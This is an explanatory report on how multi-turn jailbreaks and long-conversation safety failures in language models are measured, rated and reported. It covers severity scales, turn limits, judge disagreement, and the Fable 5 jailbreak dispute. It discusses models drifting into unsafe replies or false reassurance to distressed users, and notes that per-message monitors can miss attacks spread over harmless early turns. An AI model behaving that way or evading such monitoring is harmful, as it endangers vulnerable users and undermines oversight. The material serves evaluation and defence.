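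*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used simulated patients who began with everyday stress and moved gradually towards topics where a chatbot should be careful. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns and stopped at the first breach. Straight Arrow gives the average failure rate as 88% and the average length as 9.21 turns. A test limited to five turns would presumably have missed many of these failures. The definition of failure was broad, however, and included definitive reassurance, such as telling users they were definitely fine. The simulated patients weren't trying to extract dangerous information, but the researchers designed them to put increasing pressure on the model, so they were more demanding than an average user.

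Because the pressure rose with the turn number, the test cannot show whether length or pressure caused the failures. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) has a better design, in which every conversation has 16 turns and only the first 12 vary. The last four always combine moderate distress with a risk of harm. Before that, one version has four turns each of no distress, mild distress and moderate distress, another includes eight turns of mild distress, and a third includes eight of moderate distress. If models handle the last four turns differently across versions, the cause must be how the user got there, since the length is the same.

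Most researchers also test models through a programming interface rather than the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

| Test | Length | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* | About 18 turns on average | Messages written in advance |
| *The Slow Drift of Support* | Up to 20 turns | Puts growing pressure on the model |
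| *Lost in Delusion* | 16 turns | A language model playing one of 30 characters |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | 20 turns | Delusional or conspiratorial themes |

*AI Psychosis* (2026) also found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, but that intervening during the conversation could reduce it. McGill University points out that many papers in this area are preprints, which other scientists have not formally reviewed.

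*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a decline, but the user in its test was more hostile and pursued one harmful goal throughout. The researchers scored every turn and found that safe responses became less common as the conversations continued, across models from several developers. They attribute this to sustained persistence and say that they did not isolate the effect of the number of turns.

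None of the four tests in the table goes beyond 20 turns. The conversations that Moore and colleagues collected were about twice that long on average, and Brooks's was far longer. Nobody knows whether the results would continue in the same direction over hundreds of turns.

### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a model's output will turn from acceptable to harmful. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) attributes the turn to attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes a competition between two kinds of content.

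They represent each piece of content as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. B is acceptable content, D is undesirable content, and P is any item already in the conversation. The dot product of two vectors, such as P·B, is larger when they point in similar directions. The model blends the vectors in the conversation, giving some more weight than others, and produces B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with the blend. If it produces B, that B joins the conversation and affects the next choice. When B·D is larger than B·B, each acceptable output pushes the blend towards D. The number of acceptable outputs before the change is

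n* = [sum over the conversation of (P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T controls how sharply attention focuses. The top line is the lead that the conversation so far gives to acceptable content. The bottom line is how much of that lead each further acceptable output uses up.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5), T = 1 and a conversation that contains the prompt (0.4, −0.3) twice and other content twice. If the other content is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the lead is about 0.02. Each acceptable output uses up about 0.15, so the model tips after one output. If the other content is (−0.2, −0.2), which leans away from D, the lead is about 0.51 and the model tips after four outputs. What the user and model discussed earlier can therefore hasten or delay a failure. The formula counts pieces of output, which do not convert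 into exchanges.

They tested the formula on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six small models. It correctly predicted whether the harmful output would come immediately or later in 16 of the 18, or in 15 of 16 after they left out two that were too close to call. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right 13 times, so the formula gained only three cases, which could easily be luck. Because the harmful output came immediately in those 13 cases, the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

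*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) recalculates the formula at each turn and adds a model with 12 billion parameters. The paper reports 19 correct predictions out of 21. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives the same figure for the version published in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19. That count may again leave out two borderline cases.

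Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield who was not involved in the research, told Live Science (*Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*) that the formula cannot represent safety training and that the researchers had tested only old, basic models. Johnson replied that these models have the same basic design as the leading ones and that some were fairly large. But he and Huo accept that safety training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent tipping for a given subject. Outsiders can't check this on ChatGPT or Claude, because the calculation requires numbers from inside the model. For now, the formula is an interesting hypothesis about small models, and users and developers can't use it to work out how many turns are safe.

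### When a late failure is a likely one

Suppose that a chatbot never gives an unsafe reply in its first 200 turns, and that each later reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe. A tester with a 20-turn limit could run a million conversations and record no unsafe replies. A user who reaches turn 400 has an 87% chance of having received at least one unsafe reply. If one conversation in 10,000 gets that far, ten million conversations would include 1,000 that do, and about 870 of those would contain an unsafe reply.

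This failure is close to certain for users who reach turn 400, so its severity depends on how many people have conversations that long and on who they are. A red-teamer might reasonably call it unlikely, since few attackers would sit through 200 harmless exchanges when a faster method might work.

Those people are unlikely to be a random sample. Moore and colleagues' 19 participants were all lonely or attached enough to express affection for the chatbot, and romantic messages were associated with longer conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Most of them may have short conversations that ChatGPT handles well, but OpenAI has not published how long these conversations are.

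A single bad reply to a person in crisis can be serious even if it comes after hundreds of good ones, because the person may not need any materials or skill to come to harm. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer usually still needs both to do harm with it.

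## How do severity scales treat the length and effort of an attack?

A severity rating should measure how much real-world harm a failure makes possible, so that a developer or a government can decide how quickly to act. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a jailbreak of one of Anthropic's models, and they had no common scale for comparing their views. Anthropic and several other groups have since proposed scales. Effort affects the score on some of them, but none of the main proposals has an axis for the number of turns an attack takes.

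### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards against help with cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

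The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's account puts the prompt at three words, which would make it about as short as an attack can be. (Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives this as a report, and Anthropic's post does not mention the length.)

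Officials said little in public about how much harm the jailbreak could do. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The source's credibility is a reason to believe the report, but it doesn't show how severe the jailbreak was. Officials also complained anonymously to Axios, mostly about Anthropic's conduct, as repeated in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The officials accused the company of releasing the model before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse for new models, and of knowing that someone might jailbreak it.

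Anthropic first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. After about two weeks of joint review, it argued that the finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

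Most of the outside experts who commented agreed with Anthropic. More than 100 security specialists and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other available models could also find software flaws. Techzine also considered the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted it knew few details. CNAS, writing before Anthropic published its test results, said the severity was still contested.

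Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the result. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have gotten Fable 5 to produce. The government has not published an opposing technical case, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had seen something worse or had only reacted to the word "jailbreak".

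### How the draft scale works

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes, which Anthropic outlined in June and defined more fully in the draft.

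| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct tasks |
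| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

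If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the grader may raise but never lower. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known flaws that increases the overall risk.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the severity scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0. Both are easy to carry out, but they differ in what the attacker gains.

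Anthropic also shows how a jailbreak's rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped an attacker find it just before then would have provided something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this logic, the Amazon finding would probably have received a low rating. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain was small or zero, and a score of zero would make the finding CJS-0 regardless of the prompt's length. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. That is a reason for some caution, because Anthropic wrote the scale's first draft just after the dispute.

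The discoverability axis is ambiguous in the same case. A technique gets the full score if it is very easy to find, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A three-word prompt that Amazon reported privately could fit both descriptions. Zero seems too low, because anyone else could find the same three words by chance.

### One harmful output, four ways to get it

Suppose four jailbreaks produce the same harmful output with equal accuracy and work on the same range of tasks. The first is public and needs one message. The second is public and takes 25 exchanges, with the user's messages fixed in advance. The third is also public and takes 25 exchanges, but a skilled person has to read each reply and improvise the next message. The fourth needs one message, but specialists spent months finding it and have kept it confidential.

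| Axis | One message, public | 25 exchanges, fixed messages | 25 exchanges, improvised by a person | One message, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Breadth | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Nearly as high | Lower | High |
| Discoverability | Full score | Full score | Full score | Zero |

The second and third jailbreaks have the same number of turns but should get different ratings for ease of weaponization. A program can send 25 fixed messages with almost no human effort, but improvising each reply takes a skilled person's time.

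The months of searching lower the fourth jailbreak's discoverability score but not its score for ease of weaponization, which the grader assigns as if the attacker already had the technique. This separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. If someone leaks the technique, its discoverability rises to the full score and its rating matches that of the first jailbreak, even though the model hasn't changed.

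A longer attack may also change the capability gain. Suppose the technique gives ten answers, only one of which works, and only a security expert could tell which. Anthropic would lower the capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. It would have much less reason to do so if the attacker could run all ten and see which one worked. Anthropic counts skill in cybersecurity under capability gain and skill in prompting language models under ease of weaponization, so a grader who learns only from a report that an "expert" was needed can't tell which of the two is affected.

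### Should a long attack get a lower rating?

People who would lower the rating argue that effort keeps most attackers out. An attack that needs an hour of skilled conversation for every answer is available to fewer people, and each of them gets fewer answers. A 25-exchange attack also gives the developer more chances to notice. If a monitor had a 2% chance of catching each exchange, and the chances were independent, it would catch a one-message attack 2% of the time. For 25 exchanges the figure would be

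1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%

None of the four axes directly measures the chance of getting caught, although that chance may be the best reason to treat a long attack as less dangerous. This reasoning assumes that each exchange adds an independent chance of detection. If the early exchanges look harmless and the monitor checks each message separately, the first 20 may barely raise the overall chance.

The opposing argument is that automating an attack removes the effort. Language models already write the attacker's side of the conversation in many tests, so the third jailbreak in the table could become much easier to use once a model can improvise as well as the skilled person. Long attacks may also be shortened, as when Ha and colleagues merged conversations into single prompts, though these usually drew fewer complete answers.

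*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from FAR.AI, reports 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The random attacks, which had no human steering, included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6.3%) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%). The expert-guided attacks included 385 for Grok (77%) and 231 for Gemini (about 46%). Expertise greatly raised the success rate, but an attacker without it could still have found a universal jailbreak for either model by letting the software run.

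In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso makes a sensible distinction between a technique that needs an expert and one that someone can build into a tool that works consistently. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to which kind a technique is, because a tool can run a fixed conversation of 50 exchanges, while a conversation of three might depend on a person's judgement at every step.

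Part of the disagreement is about what "severity" means. Some people mean the harm that would follow if the attack succeeded, which doesn't depend on length. Others mean overall risk, which also depends on how many people could carry out the attack and how often. Length affects that risk only to the extent that a longer attack requires more effort or resources. Neither argument applies to failures in long ordinary use, where nobody is trying to break the model.

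Anthropic's rule against lowering the final level also limits how much a conversation's length can reduce its severity. A difficult, improvised conversation loses points for ease of weaponization, but a grader who still finds the attack implausible can't then lower the level. A grader can raise the level if the output is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. This seems right for rare, very serious outputs, because an attacker who needs one critical vulnerability only has to succeed once and may not care if it takes a week.

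### How CVSS scores difficult attacks

The closest model for these scales is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that Anthropic cites CVSS in its June announcement.

CVSS has a measure called attack complexity. In version 3.1 it has only two values, low and high. It is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so that the attacker has to put in some measurable effort first. The score is the sum of two parts, one for the impact of the attack and one for how easy the flaw is to exploit, rounded up and capped at 10. Attack complexity affects only the second part:

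exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

In CVSS v3, Attack Vector (AV) depends on how the attacker reaches the system, Privileges Required (PR) depends on the access rights the attacker needs, and User Interaction (UI) depends on whether a victim has to do something. Attack Complexity (AC) has a value of 0.77 when complexity is low and 0.44 when it is high.

For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet take complete control of one system, without access rights or help from a victim. Its impact is about 5.9. If the attack's complexity is low, exploitability is about 3.9 and the overall score is 9.8, which is rated critical. If complexity is high, exploitability falls to about 2.2 and the overall score to 8.1, which is still rated high. High complexity lowers the score by less than two points because a successful attack does the same harm.

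Version 4.0, published in 2023, defines attack complexity more narrowly. The measure now covers the defences an attacker must get around, and explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts needed. A separate measure, attack requirements, covers cases where success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, such as an attack that may need several launches before it works. Graders can also record whether an attacker could automate the attack, but this is optional and does not change the score.

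By analogy, a 25-exchange jailbreak that works every time would not score lower under CVSS 4.0 because of its length. One that works on only some attempts might score lower under the attack requirements metric. Software exploits often involve many steps, and security teams don't usually treat them as less serious for that reason, since a program runs the steps. Anthropic's ease-of-weaponization axis gives a similar result for automated attacks, but it puts more weight on human skill.

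Security teams have also learned that a severity score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that takes account of more than severity. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Similar data on jailbreaks would help to settle the argument about length, in which both sides are now mostly guessing how attackers behave. If attackers rarely used techniques that needed long conversations, even after those techniques became public, that would be a good case for rating such techniques lower.

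Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. An attacker targeting a model with that access may need it to keep complying for many steps, so the length of the interaction matters in a different way.

### When length makes a jailbreak worse

CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic published its first outline. They are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth is whether the jailbreak works in a single-turn conversation, a multi-turn conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. CNAS appears to list these in rising order of severity.

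On this axis, greater length indicates weaker safeguards. A jailbreak with great depth keeps working throughout a long interaction, whereas the 25-exchange attack in the earlier example needs many exchanges before it succeeds. A report could call either one a "multi-turn jailbreak", so readers could easily confuse them.

CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, says the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours but needed days to extend it to multi-turn agentic work. If a developer lowered the severity of the multi-turn version because it took longer to develop, the more useful attack would be rated less serious, unless the rating also reflected what the attacker gained. Anthropic's draft scale has no separate axis for that extra usefulness, though it could raise the rating for capability gain or breadth.

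### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

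The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, but the Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. This separates how serious an attack is from how likely it is, which people confuse under the word "severity" when they argue about length. The final rating combines the two groups, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for it, so an attack that is very easy to find and use can't earn a high rating if it gives the attacker nothing new.

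The Forum is also more specific about effort. An attack scores 0 for ease of deployment if highly knowledgeable people have to steer it with further instructions, and 3 if a novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated task. In the earlier example, the fixed 25-exchange conversation could score close to 3 and the improvised one close to 0. For ease of discovery, an attack scores 0 if finding it takes a great deal of paid computing, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Computing costs therefore count even if a program does all the searching, whereas counting only human hours would understate the effort.

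The likelihood components have the same range, so a jailbreak can lose as many points for being hard to find as for being hard to use. This may understate the severity of jailbreaks that are hard to find, because the method can leak overnight, which would raise the discovery score from 0 to 3. A technique that requires a skilled person on every use stays difficult until someone automates it.

Other groups use different measures again. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI flaws, gives jailbreaks a score from 0 to 10 in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, and for some subjects it checks the model's output for specific dangerous details and accepts a submission at 70% or more. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, is developing a system called AIVSS for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber would like the jailbreak scales to move there, partly because a scale that developers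 own would lack credibility. (Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.)

### Who decides how much effort an attack took

For now, developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They support Anthropic's draft scale but want an independent body to do the grading, with an appeals process until one exists. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and he reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

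The effort axes are especially open to such disputes. A developer can stress how skilled the tester was and how long the conversation took, while the tester can reply that a script would now do the same in a minute. Confidentiality rules could also affect the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that both Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers in their biological and chemical weapons programmes to keep findings secret unless the company agrees to disclosure. If Anthropic extended its cyber scale to those subjects unchanged, its own secrecy rules could reduce a jailbreak's discoverability score to zero. The rating would then be low partly because of a contract, which would offer little protection if an attacker found the same technique independently.

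## What must a report state before two results can be compared?

People who rate a jailbreak or choose between two models usually rely on results from different testers. Differences in the testers' conventions can reverse a ranking even when each tester has measured correctly.

### A ranking that depends on the turn limit

Suppose testers pursue the same 100 harmful goals on two models, using one conversation of up to ten turns for each goal. Model A fails on 2% of the goals at the first turn and on 40% by the tenth. Model B fails on 15% at the first turn and on 20% by the tenth.

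A looks much safer than B with a limit of one turn, but much less safe with a limit of ten. Of the 98 conversations with A that have not failed after the first turn, 38 (39%) fail later, compared with only 5 of 85 (6%) for B.

These figures don't show when A's failure rate passes B's. If both rates rise in a straight line, this happens between the fourth and fifth turns, so testers with limits of four and five turns would disagree about which model is safer. If all of A's later failures come at the tenth turn, A's rate stays lower until then. Readers need to know the turn of first failure to tell these cases apart.

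An attacker could also use the ten queries for ten separate one-turn conversations. If every goal were equally difficult and the tries were independent, A would fail on 18% of the goals and B on 80%. If some goals were harder than others, both figures would be lower, but B's would still be at least 15%, its first-turn rate. A would therefore probably look safer again, even though the attacker sent no more queries than in the long conversations.

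Even a full success-by-turn curve can't replace a separate short test. An attacker with ten turns may spend the first few on preparation, so A's 2% might only mean that the attacker seldom asked for anything harmful that early. With a limit of one turn, the attacker would have to ask immediately and might succeed more often.

### How far Cisco's tests reordered real models

Some closed models show large reversals in rank between Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests. The two tests used different prompts, so the number of turns may not be the only cause. The table ranks nine of the 15 models from the lowest failure rate (1) to the highest (9). It leaves out OpenAI's two smallest models and four Claude models, whose rates are close to those of Claude Opus 4.5.

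| Model | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 5 | 7 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 7 | 9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 8 | 5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 9 | 6 |

Of the 36 possible pairs, 13 change order between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. At least two of those changes involve gaps small enough to be chance, but others involve much larger gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 46 percentage points lower than Nova Lite's in the single-turn test and 44 points higher in the multi-turn test. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost identical single-turn rates, 34.05% and 34.15%. In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models, 7.89%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had the highest,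 88.30%.

With reasoning switched on, Grok's multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%, while its single-turn rate fell by only about 10. This is the cleanest comparison in Conley and Chang's report because they used the same test software for both versions. Grok's multi-turn rate was 15 points higher than Gemini's with reasoning off, but 30 points lower with reasoning on. Readers of a report that gives only the name "Grok 4.1 Fast" therefore can't tell which of the two models did better.

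### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. They argue that a comparison of attack success rates has to meet two conditions.

The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Testers must specify what counts as success, what range of goals they care about, and what resources and information the attacker has. The turn limit is one of the attacker's resources. A five-turn rate and a ten-turn rate therefore estimate different things, and a larger sample would only make each estimate more precise.

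The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each test measures what it claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier study. They judged that under OpenAI's policy, answering was clearly prohibited for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. A model could get a high failure rate on such a set by answering harmless questions.

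*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues from statistics that a failure rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company.

Kaur also shows why a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. If an attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, it is nine times as likely to fail on a safe model as on an unsafe one. But you can't infer which kind you have from a failure if the attack breaks both kinds 90% of the time. A tester can address this by running the same attack on a reference model whose weaknesses are known.

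The easiest way to get comparable rates is to test both models together. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A judge can still misclassify one model's responses more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

They exempt red-teaming that sets out only to show that a failure is possible, such as Mindgard's long conversation with Claude. Mindgard's report needs no success rate, but the number of exchanges and abandoned attempts would still help readers judge how easily someone else could reproduce the failure.

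### The details and the errors they prevent

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit and stopping rule | A model looks strong because the tester stopped early |
| Turn of first failure | Nobody can work out the rate for a shorter limit |
| Deleted or resampled messages | A long search looks like a short chat |
| Attempts per goal | The best of many tries looks like the result of one |
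| Human or automated tester | A weak attacking program makes a model look strong |
| Time and skill | Readers can't tell whether a novice could do the same |
| Judge | A difference in judging looks like a difference in safety |
| Denominator | Readers compare a rate by attack with a rate by conversation |
| Active safeguards | Readers take a result for the bare model as a result for the product |
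| Model version and settings | Two systems with different behaviour share one name |

The stopping rule must specify which replies the judge considers. In Jamil and Schmitt's three-turn medical conversations, 53.1% of the final replies were unsafe. But if one unsafe reply at any turn makes the conversation a failure, their totals imply a rate just over 70%. Two reports could give these different figures for the same conversations and both call them the "three-turn failure rate".

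The denominator also matters within a single report. Conley and Chang ran only five attacks for most combinations of model and subject, so those success rates must be multiples of 20%. A rate of 60% means three successes, and one more would have made it 80%. They warn against treating these rates as precise, but a journalist who quoted one without the denominator would give readers no sign that it is imprecise.

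Testers should also describe the mix of attacks. Conley and Chang used five main families of multi-turn attack, whose average success rates across the models ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%. Using more of one family could therefore shift an overall rate by several percentage points. The differences between models were much larger, with 79.51 to 89.25 points separating the most and least vulnerable models within each family.

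Safeguards outside the model can also change a ranking. Suppose one model fails on 25% of goals, and its product has a filter that stops 90% of the harmful replies. Another model fails on 10%, and its product's filter stops half. The first product fails on 2.5% of goals and the second on 5%, although the first model is worse. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such layers reduce the risk without eliminating it. A report should state which filters were running and whether the tester could see when a filter had stopped a reply.

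### How the judge can change the winner

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the judging program to decide what counted as harm.

They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies, produced by one attack on two older open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight judges agreed in rejecting 918 replies and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labeled as successes.

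| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed most of the model's successful misinformation replies. OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look less safe, mainly because it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Only the gap from OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

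The success rate also depends on the judge's cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. A report must therefore state more than the judge's name. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report its instructions, version and cutoff as well.

All eight judges found a second attack, which altered the model itself, between 58 and 91 points more successful than the first. So a reader can have some confidence in a very large gap even if the judge is imperfect, but has reason to doubt a gap of a few points. The human labels came from one person, and the replies were single-turn, so the study can't show how much judges disagree about long conversations. They may well disagree more, because they also have to decide how much of the conversation to read.

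### When a tester finds no failures

Two reports of zero failures can provide very different amounts of evidence. If a model fails independently on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is

(1 − p)^n

Kaur uses this formula to compare two possible failure rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. With 138 prompts, a result with no failures is twice as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. With 458 prompts, it is ten times as likely.

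Even a large test provides little evidence about how rare a rare failure is. With 520 prompts, a result of zero failures is only about 1.3 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.05% as it is if the rate is 0.1%. Few developers could run enough multi-turn tests to distinguish such rates, since each conversation takes many queries. This calculation also assumes independent trials, so five attacks on the same goal provide less evidence than attacks on five unrelated goals. A report of zero failures should therefore state both the number of conversations and the number of separate goals.

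### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to agree on good practice for AI evaluation, but much of their guidance covers simpler tests. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, and should check automated scores against human judgements. They may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance, as long as they document the changes. The document explicitly excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

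In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover the steps from setting objectives to reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a related publication, which warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. All three problems occur in multi-turn tests, for instance when a tester treats several attacks on one goal as independent trials.

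The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for testing the measures meant to stop people misusing a model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. The international network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the evaluators meant to test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Others could hardly reproduce a multi-turn test without knowing its turn limit, retries and settings, so the code arguably requires evaluators to record these details even if it doesn't list them.

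MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, has a more detailed list of what to record. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) ask for the judge's configuration, the scoring rules, the model version, the attack configuration, and a timestamped log of prompts and replies. They used the same judge for every system. But the benchmark covers only single-turn conversations in English, and the methodology that MLCommons (2026) released in February is also for single-turn attacks. For longer conversations, the list would also need the turn limit, the retries and the turn of first failure.

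Goel and colleagues report a "resilience gap", the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack. Conley and Chang want developers to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 points. A gap is useful only alongside the two rates. Cisco's 15-point rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study, but would not flag a model that failed 80% of the time in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Conley and Chang also want success rates by attack family for every new model. They do not ask developers to publish the turn limit, and they leave it out of their own report.

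### What developers' system cards report

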